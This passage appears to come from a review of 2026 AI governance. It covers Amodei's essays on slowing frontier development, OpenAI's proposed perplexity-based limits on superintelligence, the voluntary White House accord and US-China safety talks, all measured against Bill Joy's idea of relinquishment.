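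In September, Amodei (2026) made a stronger appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, similar to what some supervisors have inside banks, and the company has since begun working with evaluators. Evaluators inside a company can see things that chip inspectors can't, such as whether a model passed its safety tests.

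But Amodei (2026) rejects relinquishment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a law that would let regulators block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor, except in safety work.

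The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence makes others race too, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the field, but says it can also raise its rivals' standards. It is hard to tell which effect is larger because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

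On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. This is a conditional promise to relinquish superintelligence, but OpenAI would apparently decide for itself whether the condition had been met. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal names no one to verify the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them.

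OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Pachocki admitted that the figure is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable.

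### What governments agreed to

In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that a few days before the signing, Trump said the United States would not slow its development of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules that might restrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

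The two governments nevertheless began a formal dialogue in September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they aim, among other things, to share ways to test advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has recommended that the US government also use the talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. As of early December, neither government had agreed to limit how capable its AI may become, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month.

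According to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, they did agree in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest any government came to relinquishment in 2026, and it is very fine-grained, since each country would give up one use of AI and keep the technology. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds leaves much the same record as one who has thought about it.

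No company or government stopped pursuing more capable AI in 2026, so none practiced relinquishment in Joy's sense. Joy warned that an arms race over these technologies would be very hard to end once it began. Amodei and Trump both now cite the need to stay ahead of other countries as a reason not to stop.
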